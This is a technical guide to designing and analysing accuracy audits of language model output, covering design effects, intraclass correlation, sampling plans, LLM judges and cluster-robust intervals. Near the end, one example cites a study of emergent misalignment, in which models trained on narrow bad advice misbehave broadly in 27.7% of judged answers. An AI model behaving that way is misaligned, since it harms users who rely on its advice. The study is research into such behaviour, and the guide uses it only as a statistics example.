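Checking more claims in the same 20 responses soon stops helping. Dividing Gm by the design effect and rearranging gives

effective sample size = G/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

As m grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the effective sample size approaches G/ρ but never exceeds it. For the invented audit, the limit is 20/0.343, or about 58. Checking 20 claims per response instead of ten would double the work but raise the effective sample size only from 49 to 53. Checking 50 per response, or 1,000 claims in all, would raise it to 56. Even if the auditor knew the exact accuracy of all 20 responses, they would still be a sample of only 20 from the log.

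However many claims a response contains, they provide no more information than 1/ρ independent claims, which is about three here. The same limit applies to the repeated ratings in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. On the main test set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so even an unlimited number of repeated ratings would provide no more information than one or two independent ones.

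*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests whether models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.896 and the design effect was about 40. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error was 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 if the questions were treated as independent. The effective sample size, about 130, was already more than 99% of the maximum possible with that number of rules, so writing more questions about the same rules would add almost no precision.

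The correction also removes the apparent gain from a finer extractor. Suppose an extractor lists every claim in the invented audit twice, producing 400 claims. Each claim now has an exact copy in the same response, which raises the average correlation to 0.377. With 20 claims per response, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.377, or about 8.2. The effective sample size is still 400/8.2, or about 49.

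The ceiling of 58 assumes that ρ stays the same as the auditor checks more claims. ρ may fall if much of the correlation comes from neighbouring claims, because extra claims add mostly distant pairs. ρ also depends on how the auditor picks claims. Kalton and colleagues note that households from one small part of a village are likely to be more alike than households spread across it. By the same reasoning, the first ten claims of a response will probably have a higher ρ than ten claims drawn at random from the whole response.

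### Responses of different lengths

Real responses rarely contain equal numbers of claims. Using the average number m̄ in the formula makes the loss look too small, because a long response contributes more pairs of correlated claims than a short one saves. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a version that allows for this:

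design effect = 1 + ((1 + cv²)m̄ − 1)ρ

Here cv is the coefficient of variation of cluster size, which is the standard deviation of the number of claims per response divided by the mean. They recommend adjusting for unequal sizes when cv is above 0.23. The quantity (1 + cv²)m̄ is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which is the average number of claims in the response that a randomly chosen claim belongs to.

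Suppose 20 responses again supply 200 claims, but ten have 4 claims, six have 10 and four have 25. The mean is still 10. The squared sizes sum to 3,260, and 3,260/200 is 16.3, so cv² is 0.63 and cv is 0.79. With ρ at 0.343, the design effect is 1 + 15.3 × 0.343, or about 6.2. The effective sample size is 32, compared with 49 when every response has 10 claims.

That figure is for claim-weighted accuracy. Response-weighted accuracy has a different formula:

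effective sample size = G/(ρ + (1 − ρ) × average of 1/mᵢ)

The average of 1/mᵢ is 0.163 in this example, so the effective sample size is about 44. Response-weighting is more precise because the four long responses no longer make up half of the total. But precision is a poor reason to switch from one measure to the other, because they measure different things.

Even if an audit checks exactly ten claims in every response, claim-weighted accuracy still requires weighting responses by length, so the problem remains. Gabler and colleagues' version of the formula then becomes (1 + cv²)(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where cv now describes the weights. If the full responses vary in length as much as those in the example, the design effect is 1.63 × 4.08, or about 6.7, and the 200 claims have an effective sample size of about 30.

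All these formulas assume that a response's accuracy is unrelated to its length. The medical literature calls a link between the two "informative cluster size", and *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* gives the example of large and small hospitals that differ in staff experience. Longer responses from language models similarly tend to be less accurate. If the responses furthest from the average accuracy are also the longest, the formula understates the loss. Suppose one of the four 25-claim responses has 20 of the audit's 30 errors, the other three long ones have 2 each, and four of the ten-claim responses have 1 each. Analysis of variance gives a ρ of 0.45, and the formula gives a design effect of 7.9. A cluster-robust calculation, which works directly from each response's total, gives about 11, which reduces the effective sample size from 25 to 18.

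When responses contain different numbers of claims, the m in the analysis of variance also changes, to (N − Σmᵢ²/N)/(G − 1), where N is the total number of claims. In the example its value is 9.7. Statistical software makes the substitution automatically.

### How uncertain ρ is with 20 responses

An estimate of ρ from 20 responses is rough. Mondal and colleagues describe an interval that is exact if the data are normally distributed. It starts from the ratio F = B/W, which is 6.21 here, and divides it by the upper and lower 2.5% points of the F-distribution with 19 and 180 degrees of freedom, about 1.81 and 0.46:

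- lower limit: (6.21/1.81 − 1)/(6.21/1.81 + 9) = 0.20
- upper limit: (6.21/0.46 − 1)/(6.21/0.46 + 9) = 0.56

The design effect could therefore be anywhere from 2.8 to 6.0, and the effective sample size anywhere from 33 to 72.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because the marks are zeros and ones and the response accuracies are far from normally distributed. Half of the responses are 100% accurate, and a few are far below the rest. The response with eight errors contributes 42% of the between-response sum of squares (4.225 of 10.1).

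Without that response, 168 of 190 claims are correct, so accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. B falls to 0.314, W to 0.0807 and ρ to 0.22. The design effect is 3.0, which gives the remaining 190 claims an effective sample size of 63, larger than that of the full 200. Removing any one of the other 19 responses instead leaves ρ between 0.33 and 0.38.

To get a jackknife standard error for ρ, the auditor leaves out each response in turn, recomputes ρ, adds up the squared deviations of the 20 results from their average, multiplies by 19/20 and takes the square root. This gives 0.13, whereas a large-sample formula that assumes normal data gives 0.09. An interval of 1.96 jackknife standard errors either side of the estimate runs from 0.08 to 0.60. These limits are only a guide, because the jackknife is unreliable with 20 very uneven responses.

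The bad response should stay in the sample if its errors are real. The auditor should check it by hand, because the checker may have compared its claims with an article about the wrong person. If 5% of the queries in the log produce responses this bad, about 36% of audits with 20 queries would include no such response (0.95²⁰ = 0.36). Those audits would tend to overestimate accuracy and give a lower ρ, which would make the overestimate look more precise.

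### Which estimator to use

Analysis of variance is a sensible default for an audit. It was designed for continuous measurements, but statisticians also use it for binary data. The R package *ICCbin* (Hossain and Chakraborty, 2026) offers it alongside 15 other estimators for binary outcomes. Several of these compare pairs of marks from the same cluster, as the calculation that gave 0.33 above does. Ridout (1999), in *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data*, compared many such estimators by simulation. Several did well, but those based on extended quasi-likelihood were substantially biased in some circumstances. In the invented audit, the difference between 0.33 and 0.34 is trivial compared with the sampling error.

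Putting the log-odds correlation from a logistic model into the design effect is a much larger mistake, because that correlation is too high for right-or-wrong marks, as the previous section explained. A study of diabetes care in British general practices, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, also found a large gap between the two kinds of ρ. *Sibling Models, Categorical Outcomes, and the Intra-Class Correlation* (2020) recommends fitting a linear model directly to the zeros and ones instead, because the resulting ρ does not depend on an assumed underlying scale.

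For binary outcomes, ρ also depends on how common the outcome is. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* therefore advises estimating ρ separately for each group in a trial. An auditor should likewise estimate ρ separately for each model, because a value from a model that is 60% accurate may not apply to one that is 95% accurate.

### Negative estimates and audits with no errors

The estimate of ρ is negative whenever B is smaller than W. If claims are independent, this happens in slightly more than half of audits, so a small negative value is not unusual. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention* does this on the grounds that negative values are sampling error, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* does the same when it computes design effects.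 Auditors should still report the original estimate, though Hossain and Chakraborty's software prints none when the result is negative.

Claims may still be correlated when ρ is set to zero. With 20 responses of ten claims each, an estimate of zero has an upper limit of about 0.11 by the F-distribution method, which corresponds to a design effect of almost 2. To be careful, an auditor can use that upper limit, or a value from a similar audit, instead of zero.

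If all 200 claims are correct, B and W are both zero and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The naive standard error is also zero, which can't be right. The auditor has to assume a value of ρ and find the highest true error rate that would still give an audit with no errors a probability of, say, 5%. For independent claims, this upper limit is 1.5%. With ρ = 1, the 200 claims count as only 20 independent observations, and the limit is 14%.

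The rough values of ρ in the previous section, 0.17 and 0.32, give effective sample sizes of 79 and 52. Treating these as numbers of independent claims gives upper limits of 3.7% and 5.6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). For the same values of ρ, that model gives limits of 2.6% and 3.6%. The heuristic is too cautious here because the effective sample size matches the variance of the accuracy figure, not the probability of seeing no errors. Both methods give limits well above the naive 1.5%.

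## Planning how many queries to ask and how many claims to check

An auditor who has a rough value of ρ can use the design effect to decide, before an audit, how to divide the work between asking more queries and checking more claims per response. The invented audit used 200 checks on 20 queries. The table shows what 200 checks would achieve under other plans, assuming ρ is 0.34 and accuracy is 85%. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors.

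| Queries × claims per response | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 1.00 | 200 | 4.9 |
| 100 × 2 | 1.34 | 149 | 5.7 |
| 40 × 5 | 2.36 | 85 | 7.6 |
| 20 × 10 | 4.06 | 49 | 10.0 |
| 10 × 20 | 7.46 | 27 | 13.5 |

For each new query, someone has to choose it, pay for the response, extract the claims and read enough of the text to understand them, in addition to checking the claims. If checking were the only expense or work, the best plan would be to check one claim from each of 200 queries.

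### The cheapest number of claims per response

People who check large databases of facts face the same trade-off. In *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2019) timed one annotator on 50 facts about 50 different entities, and on 50 facts about 11 entities, with at most five facts drawn at random for each. The second task took much less time because the annotator had to identify each entity only once, for example by working out which Michael Jordan the facts were about. They therefore modelled annotation time as a fixed amount per entity plus a fixed amount per fact.

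The same model works for an audit. Let Q be the cost of each query, C the cost of checking each claim, G the number of queries and m the number of claims per response. The audit costs G(Q + mC), and its effective sample size is G/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). Dividing one by the other gives the price of one effective claim:

(Q + mC) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = Qρ + C(1 − ρ) + mCρ + Q(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

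m = √((Q/C) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a query costs five times as much as a claim and ρ is 0.34, m is √(5 × 0.66/0.34), or about 3. If each claim costs one unit, the original plan of 20 queries with 10 claims each costs 20 × (5 + 10) = 300. A plan of 37 queries with 3 claims each costs 37 × (5 + 3) = 296. Its effective sample size is 66 instead of 49, although it checks 111 claims instead of 200.

The best m for other cost ratios appears below, with 0.17 as a lower value of ρ.

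| Cost of a query ÷ cost of a claim | Best m if ρ = 0.17 | Best m if ρ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 9.9 |

Ten claims per response is the right number at ρ = 0.34 only if running a query costs about 50 times as much as checking a claim. That could be true of a research agent that runs for half an hour before producing a report, but it is unlikely for a chatbot that answers in seconds, when each check requires a web search and another model call.

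Few studies measure the time needed to start a new group relative to the time needed for one check. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) had experts check whether software had matched names in biomedical abstracts to the right entries in standard vocabularies. The experts worked through the matches in groups that shared a name. A match took 13.0 seconds to check when the previous one was in the same group and 24.6 seconds when it was not. Starting a new group therefore added 11.6 seconds, or 0.9 times the length of a check. At that ratio and a ρ of 0.34, the best m is 1.3.

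Martinelli and colleagues checked up to five matches per group, a number they took from Gao and colleagues' work, and estimated that grouping saved 29% of the experts' time. That saving is for checking the same number of matches, which give a less precise estimate when grouped. The groups averaged 2.6 matches, so the time saved would outweigh the lost precision only if ρ were below about 0.25.

The auditor does not need to know ρ or the costs exactly, because the effective sample size changes slowly around the best m. With a budget of 300 and a cost ratio of 5, any m from 2 to 5 gives an effective sample size between 63 and 66. If ρ were at either end of the previous section's interval, 0.20 to 0.56, choosing m = 3 would give an effective sample size less than 4% below that of the best m.

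Checking fewer claims per response also makes the margin of error easier to predict. Over the same range of ρ, the design effect runs from 1.4 to 2.1 with three claims per response, but from 2.8 to 6.0 with ten.

To plan for a given margin of error, the auditor first calculates how many independent claims would achieve it. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 85% accuracy, that is 0.1275 × (1.96/0.05)², or 196 claims. The number of queries needed is then 196 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m). Checking ten claims per response instead of three reduces the number of queries from 110 to 80 but raises the total cost from 880 to 1,200.

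### Choosing claims within a response

The auditor should extract all the claims in a response, number them, and draw m at random. As earlier sections explained, the first m claims tend to be more accurate than the rest and more alike.

Drawing claims at random also helps with planning, because every pair of claims in the response is equally likely to enter the sample. The average correlation between checked claims is therefore the same whether m is 3 or 30, and a plan for three claims can use the ρ from an audit that drew ten at random. If the earlier audit took the first ten, its ρ is probably too high.

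Spacing the checked claims evenly through the response can work slightly better. To check three claims out of 30, the auditor can pick a random number from 1 to 10, say 4, and check claims 4, 14 and 24. Each claim still has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, and no two checked claims are next to each other.

A small random sample of claims also reduces the effect of an extractor splitting one remark into several overlapping claims. If 4 of the 60 claims in a response repeat the same fact, a random draw of three includes two or more of them only about 1% of the time.

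The choice of which claims to check must not depend on how they look. If an annotator skips claims that are hard to look up, or picks ones that seem suspicious, the sample no longer represents the response. The simplest safeguard is to have a script draw the claims and save the list before anyone starts checking.

### Choosing queries, and the weights that follow

Drawing queries at random from the whole log is valid, but the auditor can usually get a more precise estimate by dividing the log into strata (groups such as medicine, biography and software) and drawing at random from each in proportion to its share of the log. Chance then no longer affects how many queries come from hard topics.

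Suppose half of the queries in the log are on topics where the model is 95% accurate and half are on topics where it is 75% accurate. With three claims per response and an overall ρ of 0.34, stratifying lowers the variance of the accuracy estimate by 14%, about as much as adding six queries to a sample of 37. The only extra work is classifying the log. The auditor should draw at least two queries from each stratum, since one is not enough to estimate how much queries in that stratum differ.

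The strata must not depend on the results. Martinelli and colleagues grouped names by type, such as disease or gene, without using the output of the software they were testing.

Sometimes the auditor wants more queries on one topic than its share of the log would give. Suppose medicine is 10% of the log, but the auditor takes 20 of 40 queries from it and finds that accuracy is 70% there and 87% elsewhere. The unweighted average is 78.5%. Weighting each topic by its share of the log gives 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 87, or 85.3%. Each medical query now counts for 0.2 of an average query and each of the others for 1.8. If queries vary equally in both groups, these weights raise the variance of the overall estimate by 64%, so the 40 queries give about as much precision as 24 sampled in proportion to the log. In return, the estimate for medicine is more precise because it uses 20 queries instead of about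 4.

The general rule is to weight each claim by one divided by its probability of selection. If the auditor checks three claims in every response, the plain average estimates response-weighted accuracy. To estimate claim-weighted accuracy instead, the auditor can weight by length or check a fixed fraction of the claims in every response. Checking a fixed fraction gives all claims the same chance of selection but requires many checks on long responses.

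The other is to choose responses with probability proportional to the number of claims they contain and then check the same number of claims in each, as Gao and colleagues did with entities. A long response is more likely to be chosen, but each claim in it is then less likely to be checked. These effects cancel, so the plain average of the responses' accuracies is correct. In the earlier example of four short responses with 5 claims each, all correct, and one long response with 15 of its 30 claims wrong, this method picks the long response 60% of the time. The expected result is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%, which is the claim-weighted accuracy.

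Gao and colleagues knew how many facts their database held about each entity, but an auditor learns the length of a response only after generating it. Using their method therefore means generating many responses, extracting their claims, and then checking only some. This makes sense if checking is by far the largest cost, for example when doctors verify medical claims.

### When queries share a source

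Queries may not be independent either. A set of 100 test questions may consist of ten versions of each of ten original questions, and a log may contain hundreds of near-identical requests from one customer's software. The cluster is then the original question or the customer, and the auditor has to plan how many original questions or customers to include.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether the design effect can predict the loss from such sharing before an evaluation. Qiu's clusters are groups of problems with a common source, not claims within a response, so the values of ρ do not apply to an accuracy audit. But the formula is the same, and this is a rare test of it on real language model results.

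The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered every problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems, using either 100 templates with one variant each or fewer templates with more variants each, and measured how much the score varied. To predict how much using fewer templates would increase this variation, Qiu estimated ρ from templates based on 15 original questions and checked the prediction on templates based on the other 85, for 20 random splits. The median ρ was 0.74.

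| Templates × variants | Standard deviation (points) | Increase predicted by the textbook formula | Increase predicted with pool sizes | Increase measured | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | | | | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 51% | 85% |

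The three columns of increases give the standard deviation as a multiple of its value for 100 × 1, using medians over the splits. Errors in predictions from single splits ranged from −13% to +16%.

The textbook formula, √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), predicted too small an increase because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Qiu's pool was small enough that drawing 100 templates took, for example, 30 of the 40 available at the hardest level. A sample that includes most of the pool cannot differ much from the whole, so the score for 100 × 1 varied less than the formula assumes, which made the increase under the other plans larger by comparison. Qiu's better prediction multiplies the variance between sources by 1 − t/T when the sample includes t of T sources, and makes a similar adjustment for problems within a source. Leaving out these finite-population terms caused errors of 13% to 21% on GSM-Symbolic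 and 25% to 35% in Qiu's second test.

An auditor who draws 40 queries from a fixed list of 60, and only wants to know the accuracy on that list, can likewise multiply the variance between queries by 1 − 40/60. This correction is wrong if the 60 queries represent a wider population. For 40 queries drawn from a log of a million, the factor is practically 1.

The second test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories (collections of code). Qiu took the public results of 129 AI systems, estimated the variances from ten systems chosen at random, and predicted how much the scores of the other 119 would vary on samples of 40 tasks. Tasks from the same repository have little in common, with a ρ of about 0.04, but taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. For a typical system, Qiu had predicted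 an increase by a factor of 1.27 and measured 1.25, which means those 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Taking five tasks from each of eight repositories did slightly better than random sampling, with 0.96 times its standard deviation, because only ten repositories had enough tasks and using eight of them is close to stratifying.

When all 40 tasks came from a single repository, the predicted increase was 1.24, higher than the actual 1.16. Increases also varied a lot between systems. With two repositories, the middle half of systems had increases between 1.13 and 1.37. The prediction is a planning figure for a typical system, and each new system needs its own estimate of ρ once its results are in.

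In the SWE-bench test, Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its size, and took an unweighted average of the tasks. This lowered scores by 3 to 4 points compared with the full 500 tasks. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every plan.

### Intervals when there are few sources

The naive interval on GSM-Symbolic was about 13.5 points wide under every plan, although the real spread more than tripled. Its coverage therefore fell from 99% to 51%. On SWE-bench, coverage fell from 95% with random tasks to 83% with one repository.

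The first of two remedies Qiu tried was to widen the naive interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), using the ρ from the pilot data. For ten templates, this multiplies a standard error of 3.4 points by 2.77 to give 9.4, close to the true 9.2. Coverage on the concentrated plans rose to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. The textbook formula is the right one here because it and the naive standard error both assume an unlimited pool.

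The other remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates or repositories from the evaluation's own data and records how much the score changes. It needs no pilot, but it can only use the variation among the sources in the sample. On SWE-bench its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because resamples of a single repository are all identical and the interval has no width.

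Widening the intervals worked less well for a second kind of score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61. Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

### A good prediction does not identify the cause

Qiu included a third benchmark, MATH-500, as a warning. It has 500 maths problems and no record of shared sources. Qiu grouped the problems into 35 cells by subject and difficulty, treated the cells as if they were sources, and got a ρ of 0.40. When each sample consisted of 12 whole cells, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.14 times as large, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the interval raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

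Problems in a cell don't share a source, although that result looks like strong evidence that they do. The score varied because some samples had more hard problems than others. When Qiu fixed each cell's share of the sample, the naive interval covered the true value 99% of the time. The formula fits whenever a grouping explains variance, whatever the reason.

In an accuracy audit, ρ should therefore reflect only the variation that the sampling plan leaves to chance. If medical answers are less accurate than others, a ρ calculated over the whole log includes that difference. An auditor who fixes the share of medical queries should estimate ρ within topics, which usually gives a smaller value.

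The estimate of ρ can come from an earlier audit or a pilot. Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources, because predictions from six sources were off by as much as 38%. A pilot can take more model calls than the evaluation itself. The one for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so it would be worthwhile only if several evaluations used the result. A pilot for an accuracy audit needs at least two claims per response, because correlation within a response cannot be estimated from a single claim. A pilot that uses rewritten versions of the audit's own queries does not give an independent estimate of ρ.

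### More responses to the same query

Generating several responses to each query averages out some of the luck in any one of them. With K responses to each of n queries, Miller's formula for the variance of the average becomes

(Var(x) + average variance of ε/K)/n

As before, x is the model's average score on a query, and ε is the random difference between one response's score and that average. In Miller's example, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average variance of ε is 1/6. Sampling two responses per query instead of one reduces the variance of the mean score by a third, four reduce it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because extra responses to the same queries don't reduce Var(x).

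New queries reduce both parts of the variance. In the same example, two responses to each of 100 queries are as precise as one response to each of 150. One response to each of 200 queries takes the same number of model calls and is more precise. Repeating queries makes sense when new ones are scarce or expensive, or when the audit is only about a fixed set. By the earlier cost argument, the best K is √((cost of a query/cost of a response) × (average variance of ε/Var(x))). If an expert must write each query, at eight times the cost of a response, the best K in Miller's example is √(8 × 2), or 4.

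An audit of claims can also spread the checks for one query over several responses. If half of the ρ of 0.34 comes from the query and half from the particular response, checking three claims in one response to each of 37 queries gives an effective sample size of 66, while checking one claim in each of three responses to the same queries gives 83. Both designs check 111 claims, but the second requires two more responses per query.

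Wang measured how much noise comes from generation on several benchmarks. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the standard error from generation was about twice the standard error from the choice of questions. On SWE-bench Verified, for two versions of a model descended from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training), it was about six times the standard error from the choice of questions. These figures overstate how much repeating each question would help an ordinary accuracy audit, because they describe the difference between two models on the same questions, and subtracting the scores removes much of the variation in question difficulty. They also come from tasks with one right-or-wrong score, not from long factual answers.

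An auditor can separate question variance from generation variance by giving each query to the model a few times. The average of K responses still contains 1/K of the generation variance, so averages would differ between queries even if all queries were equally hard. Wang corrects for this by subtracting that share. Without the subtraction, estimates of the question variance from five answers per MATH-500 question had errors of about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce them.

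Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, is a poor substitute for repetition. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, which removes the generation noise but raises the variance between questions, Var(x), from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero repetition can't reduce it. Wang found much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise hardly changed between temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from generation at 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2. Lowering the temperature also changes the model under test, which matters if users run it at the higher setting.

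### More ratings of the same claim

An auditor can also have an automatic checker rate each claim several times and take the majority verdict, but this helps very little. For the task of judging whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the model that gained most from repetition under the standard prompt, doubling the ratings to 20 raised the figure only from 1.81 to 1.89.

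Using different models as judges is only slightly better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

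The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time on that set, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of similar items, the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. Kohli used many items on which people disagree, so an audit with clearer claims may have fewer shared errors. But a unanimous panel is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, since the panel was wrong on 9% of the items where all nine judges agreed.

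Adding queries is usually a better use of the money than rating claims a second time. In the plan with 37 queries and 111 claims, rating every claim again would cost another 111 units. For the same amount, the auditor could add 13 queries with three claims each and raise the effective sample size from 66 to 89.

### Human checks of an automatic checker

Repeated ratings do not show whether the checker is biased, so people have to check some of the same claims. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against the common practice of reporting high agreement between people and an LLM judge, then analysing the judge's scores as if people had given them. In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, the risk of a false finding was highest when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level usually described as almost perfect.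 A judge can agree with people on nearly every item and still slightly favour one system, and a large sample turns that slight bias into a statistically significant result. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowers the risk but does not remove it.

A method called prediction-powered inference uses the human checks to correct the automatic ones:

accuracy = automatic accuracy on all claims + average of (human mark − automatic mark) on the claims that people checked

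Suppose an automatic checker accepts 80% of 1,000 claims. People recheck a random 100 of the 1,000 and accept 85, whereas the checker accepted 79 of the same 100. The difference is 6 percentage points, which is added to the checker's 80% to give an estimate of 86%. A refined version of this method gives the checker's judgments less weight when they predict the human judgments poorly.

The claims that people recheck must be a random sample. If they recheck only claims that the checker rejected, they find its false rejections but none of its false acceptances, and the corrected accuracy estimate is too high. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels and finds that a judge adds little if the squared correlation between its scores and human ones is below 0.4. At 0.4, adding the judge helps about as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels.

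Human checks need to be spread over queries for the same reason that claims do. When a checker uses a thin Wikipedia page, it may wrongly reject most of the claims in that biography. An auditor who made ten human checks there would find the same problem ten times and might conclude that the checker is far too strict everywhere, while an auditor who made all ten in a biography with a good page would miss the problem.

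Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured the effect on Japanese television news. They estimated how often the prime minister was on screen from 67,062 frames in 2,266 broadcasts, with face recognition for every frame and human labels for some. Face recognition errors had a ρ of 0.50 within a broadcast. With labels for 5% of the frames, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error compared with spreading the same number of labels across all broadcasts. With labels for at least half of the frames, the choice made a difference of at most 7%.

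If an audit's checker had the same ρ of 0.50, 100 human checks in ten responses would be about as informative for estimating the correction as 18 independent checks. One check in each of 100 responses would be as informative as 100 independent checks.

The interval has to allow for the clusters too. Broska and Howes found that prediction-powered intervals contained the true value only 25% to 54% of the time when they treated frames from the same broadcast as independent. Their cluster-robust version, which uses the total for each broadcast, contained it 93% to 95% of the time, or 88% when people had labelled only about 5% of the broadcasts. Intervals based on automatic labels alone did worst. The software missed 18% of the prime minister's appearances, and even the intervals that allowed for clustering contained the true value only about 20% of the time.

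Automatic labels helped most when they came from broadcasts with no human labels, where they cut the typical error by about half if human labels were few. When the human labels already covered most broadcasts, automatic labels for the remaining frames reduced the error by at most 17%, because most of the remaining error came from the choice of broadcasts. An auditor with a cheap automatic checker should therefore run it on many more queries rather than on every remaining claim in responses that people have already checked.

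Checking several claims in one response may still save a person time. The square-root formula gives the best number of claims to check per response, using the ρ of the checker's errors instead of the ρ of the claims. If that ρ is 0.50 and starting on a new response takes as long as checking five claims, the best number is about two.

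## Computing an interval that respects the clusters

Once the claims are checked, an auditor can compute an interval without estimating ρ. The auditor adds up the results for the claims in each cluster and measures how much the totals vary. Statistical software will do this if the data have a column identifying each claim's cluster. The most likely mistake is identifying the clusters incorrectly in that column.

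### Choosing the cluster

The cluster should be the highest-level unit the auditor drew independently. The invented audit has one response per query, so the column can record either the query or the response. If it had three responses per query, the column would have to record the query, because one hard query can add three bad responses to the sample.

| How the claims entered the sample | Cluster |
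|---|---|
| Claims drawn one by one, at random, from a huge number of responses | None needed |
| Queries drawn at random, one response each | Query or response |
| Queries drawn at random, several responses each | Query |
| Templates, customers or source documents drawn at random, several queries for each | Template, customer or document |
| A few topics drawn at random, several queries from each | Topic |
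| Queries drawn at random from the whole log, across all its topics | Query |

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies models that misbehave widely after training on narrow bad advice. A judge model rated 2,100 answers to 83 prompts, and Nadaf treated each prompt as a cluster when computing the interval. The misaligned share was 27.7%, with an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

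The last two rows of the table can apply to identical data. Suppose an audit checks one claim from each of 600 queries, with 100 queries on each of six topics. Accuracy is 95% in three topics and 75% in the other three. If the log contains only these six topics and the auditor drew queries at random from all of it, another sample would have nearly the same mix of topics, so the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor first drew the six topics at random from several hundred, another sample might contain five easy topics and one hard one, so the standard error is 4.5 points.

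You can't tell from the 600 marks which figure is right. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) make the general point that the data cannot show whether the way units were sampled calls for clustering. They reject the common belief that correlation within groups is a sufficient reason to cluster, and also the belief that unnecessary clustering does no harm. In the example, clustering by topic when the queries are a random sample of the whole log would widen the margin from 2.9 points to 11.5.

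Other econometricians give more cautious advice. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe two rules of thumb: cluster at the coarsest feasible level, or at the level that gives the largest standard error. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, recommends the coarser level if its standard error is noticeably larger, but not if it is smaller. In the example, either rule would cluster by topic, however the auditor drew the queries.

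These rules make sense for economists, who often work with data others collected and worry about shocks that hit a whole region at once. An auditor knows how the sample was drawn and should use that knowledge. When the sampling is unclear, the coarser level is safer, because clustering too finely makes intervals too narrow. MacKinnon and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as the sample grows but the number of clusters doesn't.

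### Claims that belong to two groups

Some audits sample two kinds of unit and combine them. Suppose an auditor picks 20 people at random from an encyclopedia and, from a long list, 10 random questions such as where the person was born and who first employed them. The model answers every question about every person, which gives 200 claims. Two claims can both be wrong because they concern the same obscure person or answer the same difficult question.

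The variance then has three parts:

variance = variance clustered by person + variance clustered by question − variance clustered by person and question together

Each of the first two parts includes every claim's own variance and the pairs of claims that share both a person and a question. The subtraction keeps these from being counted twice.

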